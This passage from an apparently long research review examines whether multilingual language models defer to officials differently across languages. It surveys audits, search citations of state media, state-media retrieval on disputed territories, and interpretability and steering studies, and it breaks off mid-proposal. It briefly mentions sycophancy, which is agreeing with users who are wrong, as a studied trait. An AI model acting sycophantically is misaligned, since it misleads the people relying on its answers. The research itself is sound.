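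All six models rated most countries as less free than the index did. ChatGPT gave lower scores than the index to 97 percent of countries, and DeepSeek to 71 percent. On average, ChatGPT's scores were about 17 points below the index and DeepSeek's about 6 points below. The gap was larger for freer countries. The table shows the score each model would typically give a country with a very low or very high index score, based on the researchers' regression results.

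| Model | Country with an index score of 30 | Country with an index score of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18 | 67 |
| Gemini | 22 | 62 |
| Qwen | 24 | 62 |
| Mistral | 27 | 67 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 79 |
| Falcon | 31 | 50 |

Loaiza and colleagues suggest this is because journalists in free countries can write about threats to the press, so the training data contains many such reports, while authoritarian governments suppress them. This fits the GPT models' tendency to be more critical of the freest countries in those countries' own languages. But the researchers did not examine any training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

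A simpler explanation is that models avoid extreme answers. Regressing a model's error on the index gives a negative slope whenever the model's scores rise by less than one point for each point on the index. A model that often chose a middle option because it was unsure would produce such a slope even if its training data contained no critical articles. Falcon seems to fit this explanation, since its scores range only from about 31 to 50. ChatGPT fits less well because it also rates the least free countries too low. It underrates them by a larger proportion, giving a country with an index score of 30 about 61 percent of that score, compared with 74 percent for a country at 90.

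The models' ratings of their makers' countries suggest that developers also have an influence. DeepSeek rated press freedom in China nearly 20 points higher than the index did. After adjusting for how harshly each model rated countries in general, the two American models also favoured the United States by 8 to 10 points. A lack of critical reporting cannot explain the American result, since American journalists write a great deal about threats to their country's press.

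Two further tests would show whether critical reporting leads models to underrate press freedom. If it does, then among countries with similar index scores, models should underrate press freedom most where content studies find the most watchdog reporting. They should also be harsher on a free country in its own language than in English, because most of the critical reporting on it is in its own language. Loaiza and colleagues compared countries and models but not prompt languages, so their results cannot be used for the second test.

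## Whether models learn a norm of deference or repeat content

Suppose a chatbot praises Türkiye's health ministry in Turkish but not in English. The model may have learned from Turkish newspapers to defer to officials in general, or only to repeat what those newspapers write about their own government. It may also have learned neither, and be summarising a state outlet's page it just found through a web search. The trend across 37 countries comes from an audit that used only questions about the home government, and such an audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

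### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about other institutions. The table illustrates how an answer in the language of a deferential press should differ from the English answer to the same question. It contains no measurements.

| Explanation | Home government | Foreign government | Invented government | Hospital or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General norm of deference | More favourable | More favourable | More favourable | More favourable |
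| Stored content about the home government | More favourable | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Content fetched by live search | Depends on the pages found | Depends on the pages found | No difference, as there is nothing to find | Depends on the pages found |

Real newspapers blur these predictions because they also cover foreign governments. Let $F_{\ell i}$ be how much more favourable an answer about institution $i$ is in language $\ell$ than in English. With search switched off, it has two parts:

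$$F_{\ell i} = n_\ell + c_{\ell i}$$

Here $n_\ell$ is the effect of a general norm, which is the same for every institution, and $c_{\ell i}$ is the effect of what the model has read about institution $i$ in the two languages. Suppose a norm makes Chinese answers 10 points more favourable to every government, while hostile Chinese coverage makes answers about the United States 10 points less favourable. An audit of answers about the United States would find no difference between the languages, even though the norm exists.

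For an invented institution, $c_{\ell i}$ is close to zero. A difference between languages would then come from a norm of deference or from a generally friendlier tone in one language. Questions about an invented film would help distinguish the two, since a film has no authority to defer to.

A model could also learn a narrower norm than the one assumed in the table. Newspapers that believe their own country's ministers and attack foreign ones might teach a model to trust only that country's officials. The model would then trust an unfamiliar ministry in that country but no foreign government, so questions about foreign governments could not detect the norm.

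### Foreign governments in 37 languages

If models learned a general norm of deference from a less free press, the trend should also have appeared when Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, but it generally did not.

To save money, the team asked only 30 of these questions per language, 16 about the United States and 14 about China. The highest and lowest categories of press freedom contain six countries each, so each group has 96 comparisons about the United States per model. Even if the questions were independent, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about

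$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{96}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points. The test could therefore have missed a weak norm.

The one exception to the overall result was that models leaned somewhat towards China in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The models could have learned a norm of deference, but they could also be repeating content, because outlets in some of these countries may cover Beijing favorably.

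Comparing Urdu and Hindi could help show whether models learn a norm of deference or repeat content. Pakistan is a close partner of China, while India has a border dispute with it, and both countries are in the lowest category for press freedom. Models that learned a general norm would lean towards China in both languages, while models that repeat content would do so mainly in Urdu. With 14 questions per language, each result would have a margin of error of about 26 points, so this comparison would need many more questions.

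### Russia and North Korea in Chinese

To compare Chinese and English answers, the team asked far more questions about each foreign government. The Chinese answer was more favourable to Russia or North Korea in 53.5 to 77.8 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and the country. Comparisons for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

A model with a strong general norm of deference would favour all four governments more in Chinese than in English. The results seem to follow the Chinese press's positions on foreign policy more closely. Since Chinese state media also defend authoritarian governments elsewhere, a model could learn a favourable view of Russia from them without learning to trust governments in general. English coverage of Russia and North Korea is harsh, which would widen the gap between the two languages even if Chinese coverage were neutral.

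An average near 50 percent can also hide differences that cancel out. In the test with human raters, the result for questions about subjects other than China was close to 50 percent, but the individual questions seemed to fall into two clusters. In one, most raters thought the Chinese answer was more favourable, and in the other, most chose the English one. The questions covered leaders as different as Kim Jong Un, Vladimir Putin, Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A general norm of deference would have moved the whole distribution above 50 percent.

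DeepSeek-R1 is similarly selective. The team found it much more favourable than GPT-4o to China, Russia and North Korea, but less favourable to the United States, Britain and Germany. A model that simply deferred to governments more than GPT-4o does would have been more favourable to all six.

GPT-4o's somewhat friendlier answers about the United States in Chinese fit a norm of deference better than repeated content, although a generally friendlier tone could also explain them. Across all models, results for the comparison countries centred almost exactly on 50 percent.

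The retrained Llama 2 also fits the content explanation, since training on scripted Chinese news changed its answers about China much more than its answers about other countries. All this evidence makes a strong norm of deference to every government unlikely. It does much less to rule out a weak norm or one limited to officials at home. The governments in these tests are also so widely covered that content about them could easily outweigh a norm.

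### Facts that travel the same way

Prompting a model in a particular language can also bring out an institution's content when the answer involves no attitude. Waight and colleagues' side study of vaccination schedules covered 1,128 childhood doses in 59 countries. Its prompts required a single number of months as the answer, which left no room for trust or criticism.

Even so, models gave the age a country recommends for a dose more often when more of the language's speakers lived in that country. This result comes from the 487 doses for which the country's advice differed from US advice. It held when the team kept only one country per language, and when it used only doses for the first year of life, for which an answer in months is most natural.

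Models can therefore answer differently in different languages just by repeating stored statements, which may be enough to explain a favourable answer about a government. But where the official advice differed, Claude Opus still gave the American age in 50.8 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 68.8 percent.

In some cases, a model also named the country's health ministry as its source without being asked for one. A model could do this from memory, without deferring to the ministry, if it had read many copies of a schedule with the ministry's name at the top. To test for deference, researchers would have to ask the model whether a parent should follow the ministry's schedule when the family doctor advises something else.

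### Managers and doctors

If models learn a general norm of deference, it should also affect their advice about everyday life. Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 audit of personal advice includes two dilemmas that could test this. In one, the user is certain that a manager's decision is wrong, but colleagues consider open objections disrespectful. In the other, a doctor has dismissed the user's doubts about a treatment, and the family believes patients should not question doctors.

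The audit compared its 1-to-5 ratings of individualism with a benchmark from the World Values Survey. The models scored 0.26 points below the benchmark on the manager dilemma, the only one of the ten dilemmas for which the whole confidence interval for the difference was below zero. They scored above it on the doctor dilemma.

The audit's baseline is doubtful, but it was the same for both dilemmas, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The models gave more individualist advice about questioning a doctor than about challenging a manager. With the baseline added back, their advice about the manager averaged about 3.1, where 3 is balanced, compared with about 3.8 across all ten dilemmas. It was therefore more cautious than their average advice, but hardly submissive.

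A uniform norm of deference would not produce this difference between a doctor and a manager. The wording of the prompts might, because the manager prompt includes the risk that speaking up could seriously damage the user's career, while the doctor prompt includes no penalty. Advising someone to be careful with a vindictive boss is prudent and need not reflect respect for authority.

Jeripity Venkata suggests that the caution comes from professional text such as human resources guides and management forums. If so, models have learned a kind of workplace deference from writing that has little to do with the press.

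The audit gives no results by language for these two dilemmas. Across all ten dilemmas, once the prompt named the user's country, switching language moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions and had no significant effect on GPT-5.4. A norm that comes from a language's text should move all three models in the same direction, because they were presumably trained on much of the same text. The individual answers are public, but there is only one for each combination of model, dilemma, country and type of prompt, so comparing languages on the manager or the doctor dilemma alone would mostly show random variation.

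Other non-political evidence is just as uneven. Answers about children's obedience were nearly constant, and Farid and colleagues found that authority wording had mixed effects.

### A test with invented institutions

The most direct test would use questions about institutions that no newspaper has covered. A prompt might read, "The Marvell water authority says the tap water is safe again after last week's leak. Some residents still notice a strange smell. What should a family do?" Researchers would record whether the model's answer is to rely on the statement or look for independent confirmation. They would then replace the water authority with a ministry, a hospital and a company.

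Some models may simply be more trusting in one language, whoever is speaking. To control for this, the researchers could attribute the same claim to a neighbour who has no special knowledge. The measure of deference in language $\ell$ is then

$$D_\ell = A_\ell(\text{official}) - A_\ell(\text{neighbour})$$

where $A_\ell$ is the share of answers that accept the claim. Suppose a model accepts it from officials 70 percent of the time in Vietnamese and 60 percent in English, and from neighbours 50 percent of the time in both. $D$ is 20 points in Vietnamese and 10 in English. For that 10-point gap to be twice its standard error, the test would need about 380 independent scenarios for each speaker in each language.

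The names also need care, since Bladon and Bent's post-trained Qwen favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name. Researchers could use the same names in every language and place the institution in the home country in half of the scenarios and abroad in the rest. A norm that covers only officials at home would raise $D$ only in the home-country scenarios.

Such a norm could still come from schoolbooks or post-training. If it comes from the press, $D$ should be higher in languages where content studies find more loyal reporting in the news.

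### What live search adds

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The pages they fetch become part of the model's input, so different search results can change the answer even if the model's weights stay the same.

Carragher used two datasets to examine which news outlets AI systems cite. One, from the marketing-data company Ahrefs, covers citations by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Overviews in response to English questions. In the typical country, state-controlled outlets' share of citations was 0.50 to 0.99 times their share of web traffic, depending on the system, so these systems showed no general preference for state-controlled media.

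The other dataset, AI Search Arena, contains questions that people chose to ask themselves, about 40 percent of them in languages other than English. Of the citations of a country's outlets, 16.7 percent went to state-controlled media when people asked in that country's own language, compared with 6.0 percent when they asked in English.

Russia and China account for most of this difference. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Chinese produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. The evidence is much weaker when every country counts equally. State-controlled outlets received a larger share of citations than of traffic in seven of ten countries, but ten coin tosses would produce seven or more heads about one time in six. Carragher warns that statistical claims from this dataset are difficult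 to defend.

The questions also differed between languages. Someone who writes in Russian may ask about Russian politics more often than someone who writes in English. Many independent Russian outlets have closed or moved abroad, which leaves fewer alternatives to cite. A model may also cite a state news agency only to report what the government claims, without adopting the agency's view. A better comparison would use translations of the same questions and check what each answer took from the pages it cited.

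### State media and disputed territories

Li and colleagues had more control, because they chose both the questions and the articles. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim them. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, chose which country each territory belongs to. Before answering, each model received the articles most similar to the question, drawn from one of several collections.

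In one version, a question in Russian retrieved only articles from Russian state outlets, and a question in Ukrainian only articles from Ukrainian ones. This moved the models' answers in each language towards that country's claim. The researchers measured the slant by comparing how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls a territory and in the other claimants' languages. For example, rates of 80 and 40 percent would give a relative gap of 100 percent. When the articles came from each country's English-language state media, the gap exceeded 100 percent for two of the four models.

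English-language state media produced larger differences between prompt languages than the same countries' domestic-language media did. Li and colleagues suggest that articles written for foreigners are more one-sided and that models adopt views more readily from English text, but the experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Either way, the slant came from the articles the model had just received. The slant also concerned territory, so it does not show whether the models would trust a ministry or a hospital.

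In another version, the model received articles from the state media of all the claimants together. Its answers then differed less between languages, but they also agreed least often with Wikipedia, which supplied the correct answers. Wikipedia is an awkward standard because the models were also tested with its articles, which unsurprisingly improved their agreement in seven of eight settings. The four models are also old, and newer ones may handle partisan sources better.

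### When sources disagree

A search may return pages that contradict one another. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether the language of a page affects which version a model repeats. They inserted two invented, contradictory sentences, each in a different language, into a collection of up to 34 real news articles. For example, one sentence might name John Delcroft as the original singer of Cinderfax, an invented band, and the other might name John Ashwren.

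The researchers asked 12 models who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. If a model chose the name in the Chinese sentence both times, it was choosing by language.

The models almost always gave one name without mentioning the contradiction. With about 1,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 never gave both names in its 2,400 answers, and with about 25,000 words it did so in 13. The prompt asked for only a name, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions when the researchers removed that instruction. The researchers set the reasoning models to think as little as possible, so these models might detect more contradictions with more reasoning.

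Most models chose the Russian sentence less often, and with the longest texts they tended to favour the Chinese one. Several also preferred the version in the language of the question. GPT-5 nano, for example, almost never chose the Russian version unless the question was in Russian. Models from Chinese and Western companies had broadly similar preferences.

Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decided at least 90 percent of cases, but their figures suggest a larger role for language. Language decided the most comparisons, 97, between English and Russian in GPT-5 mini. Östling and Kurfalı compare this count with a maximum of 1,200, but that maximum covers all ten pairs of languages, and each pair has only 120 comparisons. Language therefore decided 81 percent of the comparisons for this pair, and English won 93 of the 97. Across all ten pairs, language decided at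 least 22 percent of this model's comparisons.

The sentences had no political content, so these preferences do not reflect opinions about governments. But a preference for the user's language could still help a government that controls its press. If a Turkish question brings up a state outlet's report in Turkish and a critical one in English, the model may repeat the Turkish report and omit the English one. The general bias against Russian would similarly put Russian state media at a disadvantage.

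### Why audits need search switched off

An audit that leaves search on cannot separate what a model learned in training from what it has just read. The result would also depend on the day's news, the user's location and which publishers let the system read their pages, so two audits a week apart could give different results for an unchanged model.

GPT-3.5 has no search function of its own, so live search cannot explain the original trend across 37 countries. But live search could distort a repeat of the audit run through a consumer app, which may search without telling the user. Researchers can avoid this by using the developer's API with search disabled.

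Most people use chatbots with search available, so its effect deserves a separate measurement:

$$S = (H_{\text{on}} - E_{\text{on}}) - (H_{\text{off}} - E_{\text{off}})$$

Suppose the average favourability ratings of answers in the home language and in English differ by 20 points with search on and 12 points with search off. Search then adds 8 points to the gap. Only the other 12 points could reflect a disposition to defer, and some of those could still come from stored content about the government.

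Researchers could also keep search off and give the model a statement from an invented ministry and a critic's reply, using the same two texts for every prompt language. The model would have no stored content about the dispute to repeat. If its answers still favored the ministry more often when the question was in Turkish than when it was in English, a norm of deference would be a likely cause.

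## Where the difference sits inside the model

If a model sides with an invented ministry more often in Turkish than in English, it may weigh official statements differently in the two languages, or it may weigh them the same way but associate the Turkish word for "ministry" with more flattering things. The answers would look alike in both cases. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

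### Neurons, features and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, adds its own output to them and passes the result on. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of Meta's smallest models, the list has 2,048 numbers.

The smallest unit that researchers study is the neuron, a component inside a layer that becomes active for some inputs and then adds a fixed pattern to the list. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* that one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Their dictionary had about 131,000 features per layer, of which at most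 32 could be active at once. Having so few active makes it easier to match each feature to a single concept.

A direction is a simpler tool. Researchers collect the activations for texts that show a trait and for texts that lack it, average each group and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average activation with the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average without it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ agree, and projection measures how far along a direction an activation $h$ lies:

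$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

In the following invented example, activations consist of only two numbers.

| Average activation | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that accept an official statement | (5, 6) | (7, 5) |
| Answers that question it | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Direction (accepting minus questioning) | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
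| Ordinary answers | (3, 3) | (5, 4) |

Both directions have length 5, so their cosine is $(3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3)/25 = 0.96$, and the model represents acceptance in almost the same way in both languages. Ordinary English answers lie at $(3 \times 3 + 3 \times 4)/5 = 4.2$ along the English direction and ordinary Turkish ones at $(5 \times 3 + 4 \times 4)/5 = 6.2$, so the model seems more accepting in Turkish.

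Part of that gap is misleading, because even the questioning answers lie further along in Turkish (3.4) than in English (2.8). It is safer to compare ordinary answers with the questioning and accepting answers in the same language. Ordinary answers lie 28 percent of the way from questioning to accepting in English and 58 percent in Turkish.

A direction may accompany a trait without affecting it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes. If the trait becomes stronger in the answers, the direction can influence what the model does.

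### What languages share

Wendler and colleagues provided influential early evidence that languages share representations inside a model in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They had Llama 2 translate single words, for example from French into Chinese, and checked which word it would have produced if it had stopped at each layer. In the middle layers, the English word was often more probable than the Chinese one, which became more probable only near the end. The researchers suggested that Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English text, represents meaning in a form closer to English than to other languages. This is a weaker claim than that it thinks in English.

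Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and they activated a shared feature for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the question and led the model to answer "large", "grand" or "大". When the team replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language.

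The experiment on opposites is a poor guide to whether a model shares attitudes across languages. The model finds opposites with one procedure for every language, and it would gain nothing by learning them separately, because the opposite of "small" means the same thing in French and in Chinese. But newspapers in different languages treat ministers differently, and learning the difference lowers the prediction loss, so the model may not use one procedure to decide whether to believe an official.

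Whole sentences with the same meaning also share features across languages. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian through Google's Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active at the end of each. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for either. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Two wordings of the same English sentence had an overlap of 0.63.

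Serbian has two alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss. The same sentence in Latin and in Cyrillic letters had an overlap of 0.73, so a change of script alone does not give a model a different set of ideas. This does not necessarily contradict Gaber and colleagues' finding that facts hardly pass between languages with no tokens in common. Their models were much smaller, and a model can have a shared feature for ministers without linking it to the same facts in both languages.

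Karne also tested the short descriptions, or labels, that other language models write for features and that auditors use to interpret them. Features labelled with a topic failed to respond to that topic up to four times as often in Serbian as in English. That ratio is probably too high, because Karne had selected features that responded to the English and Russian versions. Still, an auditor who found a feature labelled "respect for authority" could not assume that it works in Serbian. If it did not respond to Serbian text, the model might be less deferential in Serbian, or the label might only describe English text.

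### Features that belong to one language

Andrylie and colleagues searched Llama 3.2 1B for features specific to each of 15 languages. A feature qualified if it was active in at least 98 percent of one language's examples and less than half as often in any other language. Only 540 of about two million features met this standard, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features that nine or more languages shared were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

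Suppressing a language's own features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Some of the English features responded to filler words, conjunctions and punctuation. These features seem to help the model write English rather than shape the opinions it expresses in English.

The 98 percent rule excludes features that are active only in text about particular topics. A feature for the way Turkish newspapers quote ministers, for example, would be active only in text about ministers. The small number of language-specific features is therefore not evidence that attitudes are shared across languages.

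### Two searches for culture neurons

Two teams have looked for neurons associated with cultures, and they disagree about where these neurons are. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, assembled 85.2 million tokens of text from six cultures, which correspond to English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The text includes proverbs, literature and statements based on the World Values Survey. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each culture's text, converted these rates into shares and calculated the entropy of the shares.

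Suppose a neuron is active on 40 percent of the Danish tokens and 2 percent of the tokens for each of the other five cultures. Dividing each rate by the sum of all six gives 0.8 for Danish and 0.04 for each of the others, so the entropy is 0.82. A neuron equally active for all six would have an entropy of 1.79. The researchers kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, then removed those that the same test on Wikipedia text had linked to the corresponding language.

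Removing the language neurons left an average of 57 percent of the culture neurons, mostly in the upper layers, near the output. Switching these off in Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting text from the matching culture and hardly affected its predictions for other cultures. But some of the remaining neurons may respond to vocabulary rather than culture, because proverbs and poems use words that rarely appear in Wikipedia.

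Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, started from answers instead of texts. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries and scored each neuron by its contribution to the correct answer:

$$s = n \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer $y$ to question $x$. If a neuron has an activation of 2, and raising that activation by one unit would raise the probability by 0.03, the score is 0.06, so switching the neuron off should lower the probability by about six percentage points. The team excluded neurons that only helped the model handle the question format or track country names.

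The neurons they found were mostly in the shallow to middle layers and made up less than 1 percent of the total. Switching them off in Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on other questions about everyday life from 64 to 38 percent; random guessing would score 25 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons left accuracy at about 64 percent.

Yamamoto and colleagues then tried and failed to reproduce the concentration in upper layers with Gemma 3 12B, which Namazifard and Galke had also used. The neurons the entropy method selected had almost no effect on the answers to cultural questions. Yamamoto's team suggests that these neurons respond to a culture's characteristic wording, while the knowledge itself is in earlier layers. The two teams also judged success differently, one by how well the model predicted text and the other by whether it answered correctly.

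If this explanation is right, both teams' findings may be real. It would also suggest that a difference in deference arising only in the upper layers might be a matter of phrasing, such as the polite formulas of Turkish official prose. A difference arising in the middle layers would more probably affect what the model concludes.

Neither study shows much about attitudes, however. Yamamoto and colleagues also had the models predict answers to the World Values Survey. Switching off the culture neurons significantly lowered the score in only three of six models and slightly raised it in two. Neurons that they linked to a single country affected knowledge of its daily life more clearly than knowledge of its etiquette.

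### The assistant in 31 languages

Post-training gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) tested whether this character has the same internal representation in every language. The study used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights that supports more than 100 languages.

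In each of 31 languages, the model answered 50 questions about subjects such as friendship, pandemics and world peace, first as itself and then in 30 roles, including a journalist, a soldier and a genie. A judge model selected the role answers in which the model fully played the role. The assistant direction for each language is the average activation for the ordinary answers minus the average for the selected role answers.

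The 30 directions from other languages had an average cosine of 0.743 with the English direction, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili (about 68 degrees apart) to 0.911 for Spanish (about 24 degrees). By comparison, the directions from two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969 (about 14 degrees).

Random error explains little of this. Two Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886. The usual correction for noise divides the measured cosine by the square root of the product of the two agreement figures:

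$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.886 \times 0.969}} \approx 0.41$$

Even a cosine of 0.378 reflects substantial agreement, though, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

The direction tends to be closer to the English one in languages with more text, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from each language's share of pages in Common Crawl. The average cosine with English was 0.846 for languages with more than 1 percent of the pages, 0.777 for those with 0.1 to 1 percent, and 0.577 for those with less. Across languages, the share of pages had a correlation of 0.774 with the cosine and 0.904 with the length of the direction, which measures how far apart the assistant and the roles are.

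The researchers tested several other explanations. Vocabulary closer to English no longer predicted a higher cosine once they controlled for the amount of text. Languages whose words break into more tokens did have lower cosines, but the amount of text still mattered. The model also played its roles less convincingly in languages with little text, yet the pattern hardly changed when the researchers used every answer instead of only the best ones. The main trends reappeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the questions, and no native speakers checked the translations.

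Yoo and colleagues also projected the model's ordinary state in each language onto the English direction. In languages with less text, this state was further from the assistant end. If post-training reaches these languages less completely, the developer's rules on political topics might also have less effect there. But overall activity was also weaker in those languages, which can lower a projection even if the model's character is the same. As in the invented example, the ordinary state in each language needs to be compared with extremes from the same language.

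Chinese is an exception to the pattern. It has one of the largest shares of text, yet its direction had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English direction, the lowest of the high-resource languages. Its average cosine with the other non-English languages was 0.509, compared with 0.785 among those languages. The Chinese direction was also the longest of all 31.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant has something the English one lacks, perhaps a stronger element of following rules, and they point to the political restrictions in Qwen's Chinese answers. Their supporting evidence is thin. They listed the words that a direction makes the model more likely to produce, and the short list for Chinese includes "adherence" but also unrelated sexual terms. A better test would compare the Chinese direction in Gemma and Llama, since Alibaba's training cannot have affected those models.

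To explain the broader pattern, Yoo and colleagues use the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic proposed in February 2026. In this account, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a text requires some idea of who is writing it. Post-training then selects one of these characters as the assistant. If Swahili text describes helpers and AI systems differently from English text, the model may learn a different assistant in Swahili. Yoo and colleagues add that unequal amounts of post-training data could have the same effect, and that they cannot test either idea without Qwen's training data.

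This account could also explain how a model might absorb press culture. News presenters and government spokespeople are among the characters in pretraining text, and in some languages they may rarely challenge an official. If post-training builds the assistant partly from such characters, the assistant could inherit their manner. The study does not test this, and the differences it found follow the amount of text, which is not a measure of press culture. Researchers could check whether press freedom explains any of the remaining variation. The 31 languages include Vietnamese, which has plenty of text and an unfree press, and Swedish, which has less text and a free press.

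### When trait directions appear

If post-training selects from characters the model learned in pretraining, those characters' traits should have directions in the base model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong), impoliteness and humour.

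The researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait, and had the base model continue the text. They did the same with a description of the opposite character, and used the difference between the average activations as the direction for the trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but before that point the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work. Humour developed much more slowly and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

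When the team added the early directions to the finished assistant, the directions still strengthened the matching traits. Post-training had changed how strongly the traits showed. Instruction tuning made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, and preference optimisation made it harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts traits whose representations come from pretraining. The results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, except that early directions for evil had almost no effect on its finished assistant.

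This weakens the claim that a developer has to create a disposition from nothing. It could also reconcile the press view with Bladon and Bent's finding that most base models are near neutral between countries. A base model may contain a direction for favouring China but show no consistent preference because it has no settled character yet. But an early direction that can steer the assistant is not necessarily the one it uses without steering. Sycophancy is also deference to the user, who may be the one criticising the ministry.

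In the study, the earliest usable directions could still steer the model, even though they had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. The cosine of 0.378 between the assistant's Swahili and English directions therefore does not show that the two work differently. Researchers also have to test whether a direction from one language has the expected effect in the other.

### Steering opinions across languages

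Political directions seem to work across languages to some extent. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) derived directions from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. They added these directions to a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. This moved the model's English answers to the Political Compass as intended, and also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

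Steering produced far more unusable answers in some languages than in others. At the strength the researchers chose for their main English test, steering one way raised the average number of unusable Turkish answers from 0.6 to 32.8 on a 62-statement questionnaire. In English, the number never rose above 1.4. The direction probably only partly matches whatever the model uses in Turkish, because it changes opinions but also stops the model from answering.

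In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue that political directions differ between languages and that researchers should align them before steering. They tested their method on two models, from Mistral and DeepSeek, with about 7 billion weights each. It rotates the activations for each language to match the English ones as closely as possible, then applies a single correction towards neutral answers. This reduced political leanings more evenly across languages than correcting each language separately.

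The improvement is only indirect evidence that the languages started with different directions. A rotation in thousands of dimensions is flexible enough to align activations that have little in common. Using English as the reference may also add an English slant, as Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge. Together, the two studies suggest that political directions overlap enough for English ones to have an effect in other languages, but not enough to be interchangeable.

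Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied the traits closest to deference in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They extracted directions for the ten basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including conformity, tradition, security and power. For each value, they compared English answers that expressed it with answers that did not. They then steered Qwen2.5 7B while it rated, on a six-point scale, how much it resembled a described person.

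Averaged over the ten values, directions from the model's unprompted English answers raised the rating by 1.86 points in English, 2.13 in Spanish, 2.05 in French, 1.37 in Chinese and 1.29 in Korean. They were about as effective in Spanish and French as in English, and about 70 percent as effective in Chinese and Korean.

This is good evidence that a model's representations of values are largely shared across languages. It doesn't show that the model gives each value the same weight in every language, because steering tests how the model responds to an intervention, not how it behaves without one. Conformity in Schwartz's sense also concerns restraint and obedience in everyday life, and someone can obey parents and bosses but still disbelieve a ministry's press release.

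### How deference could differ, and a proposed test

None of these studies isolates deference to institutions, and there appears to be no published study that extracts a direction for it in several languages and compares them. Their results leave open at least three ways in which a model could be more deferential in one language than another:

- **A shared direction with different resting points.** The model represents deference in the same way in both languages, but its ordinary answers lie further along the direction in one of them.
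- **Separate directions.** The model has learned deference separately in each language, as something like two different habits.
- **Shared judgement, different content.** The model judges institutions in the same way, but what it has stored about a particular ministry is more flattering in one language.

If only the content differs, the model is repeating what it has read. Either of the other differences would amount to a norm of deference.

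The measurement proposed here could tell them apart, and the predictions below are untested. Researchers would write short scenarios in which an official makes a claim, some about real institutions and some about invented ones. For each scenario they would write one reply that accepts the claim and one that questions it, and native speakers would translate everything. The model would read these replies instead of writing its own, so that their content was the same in every language. Subtracting the average activations for one kind of reply from those for the other would give a direction for each language.

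Claims by a neighbour would serve as the control, as in the test with invented institutions. The researchers would also extract a direction for these claims and remove the part of the official direction that lies along it. The remainder should be specific to officials.

They would then record the model's activation at the end of each question, just before it starts to answer. With $p_\ell$ as the average projection in language $\ell$ onto a common direction, the resting point is

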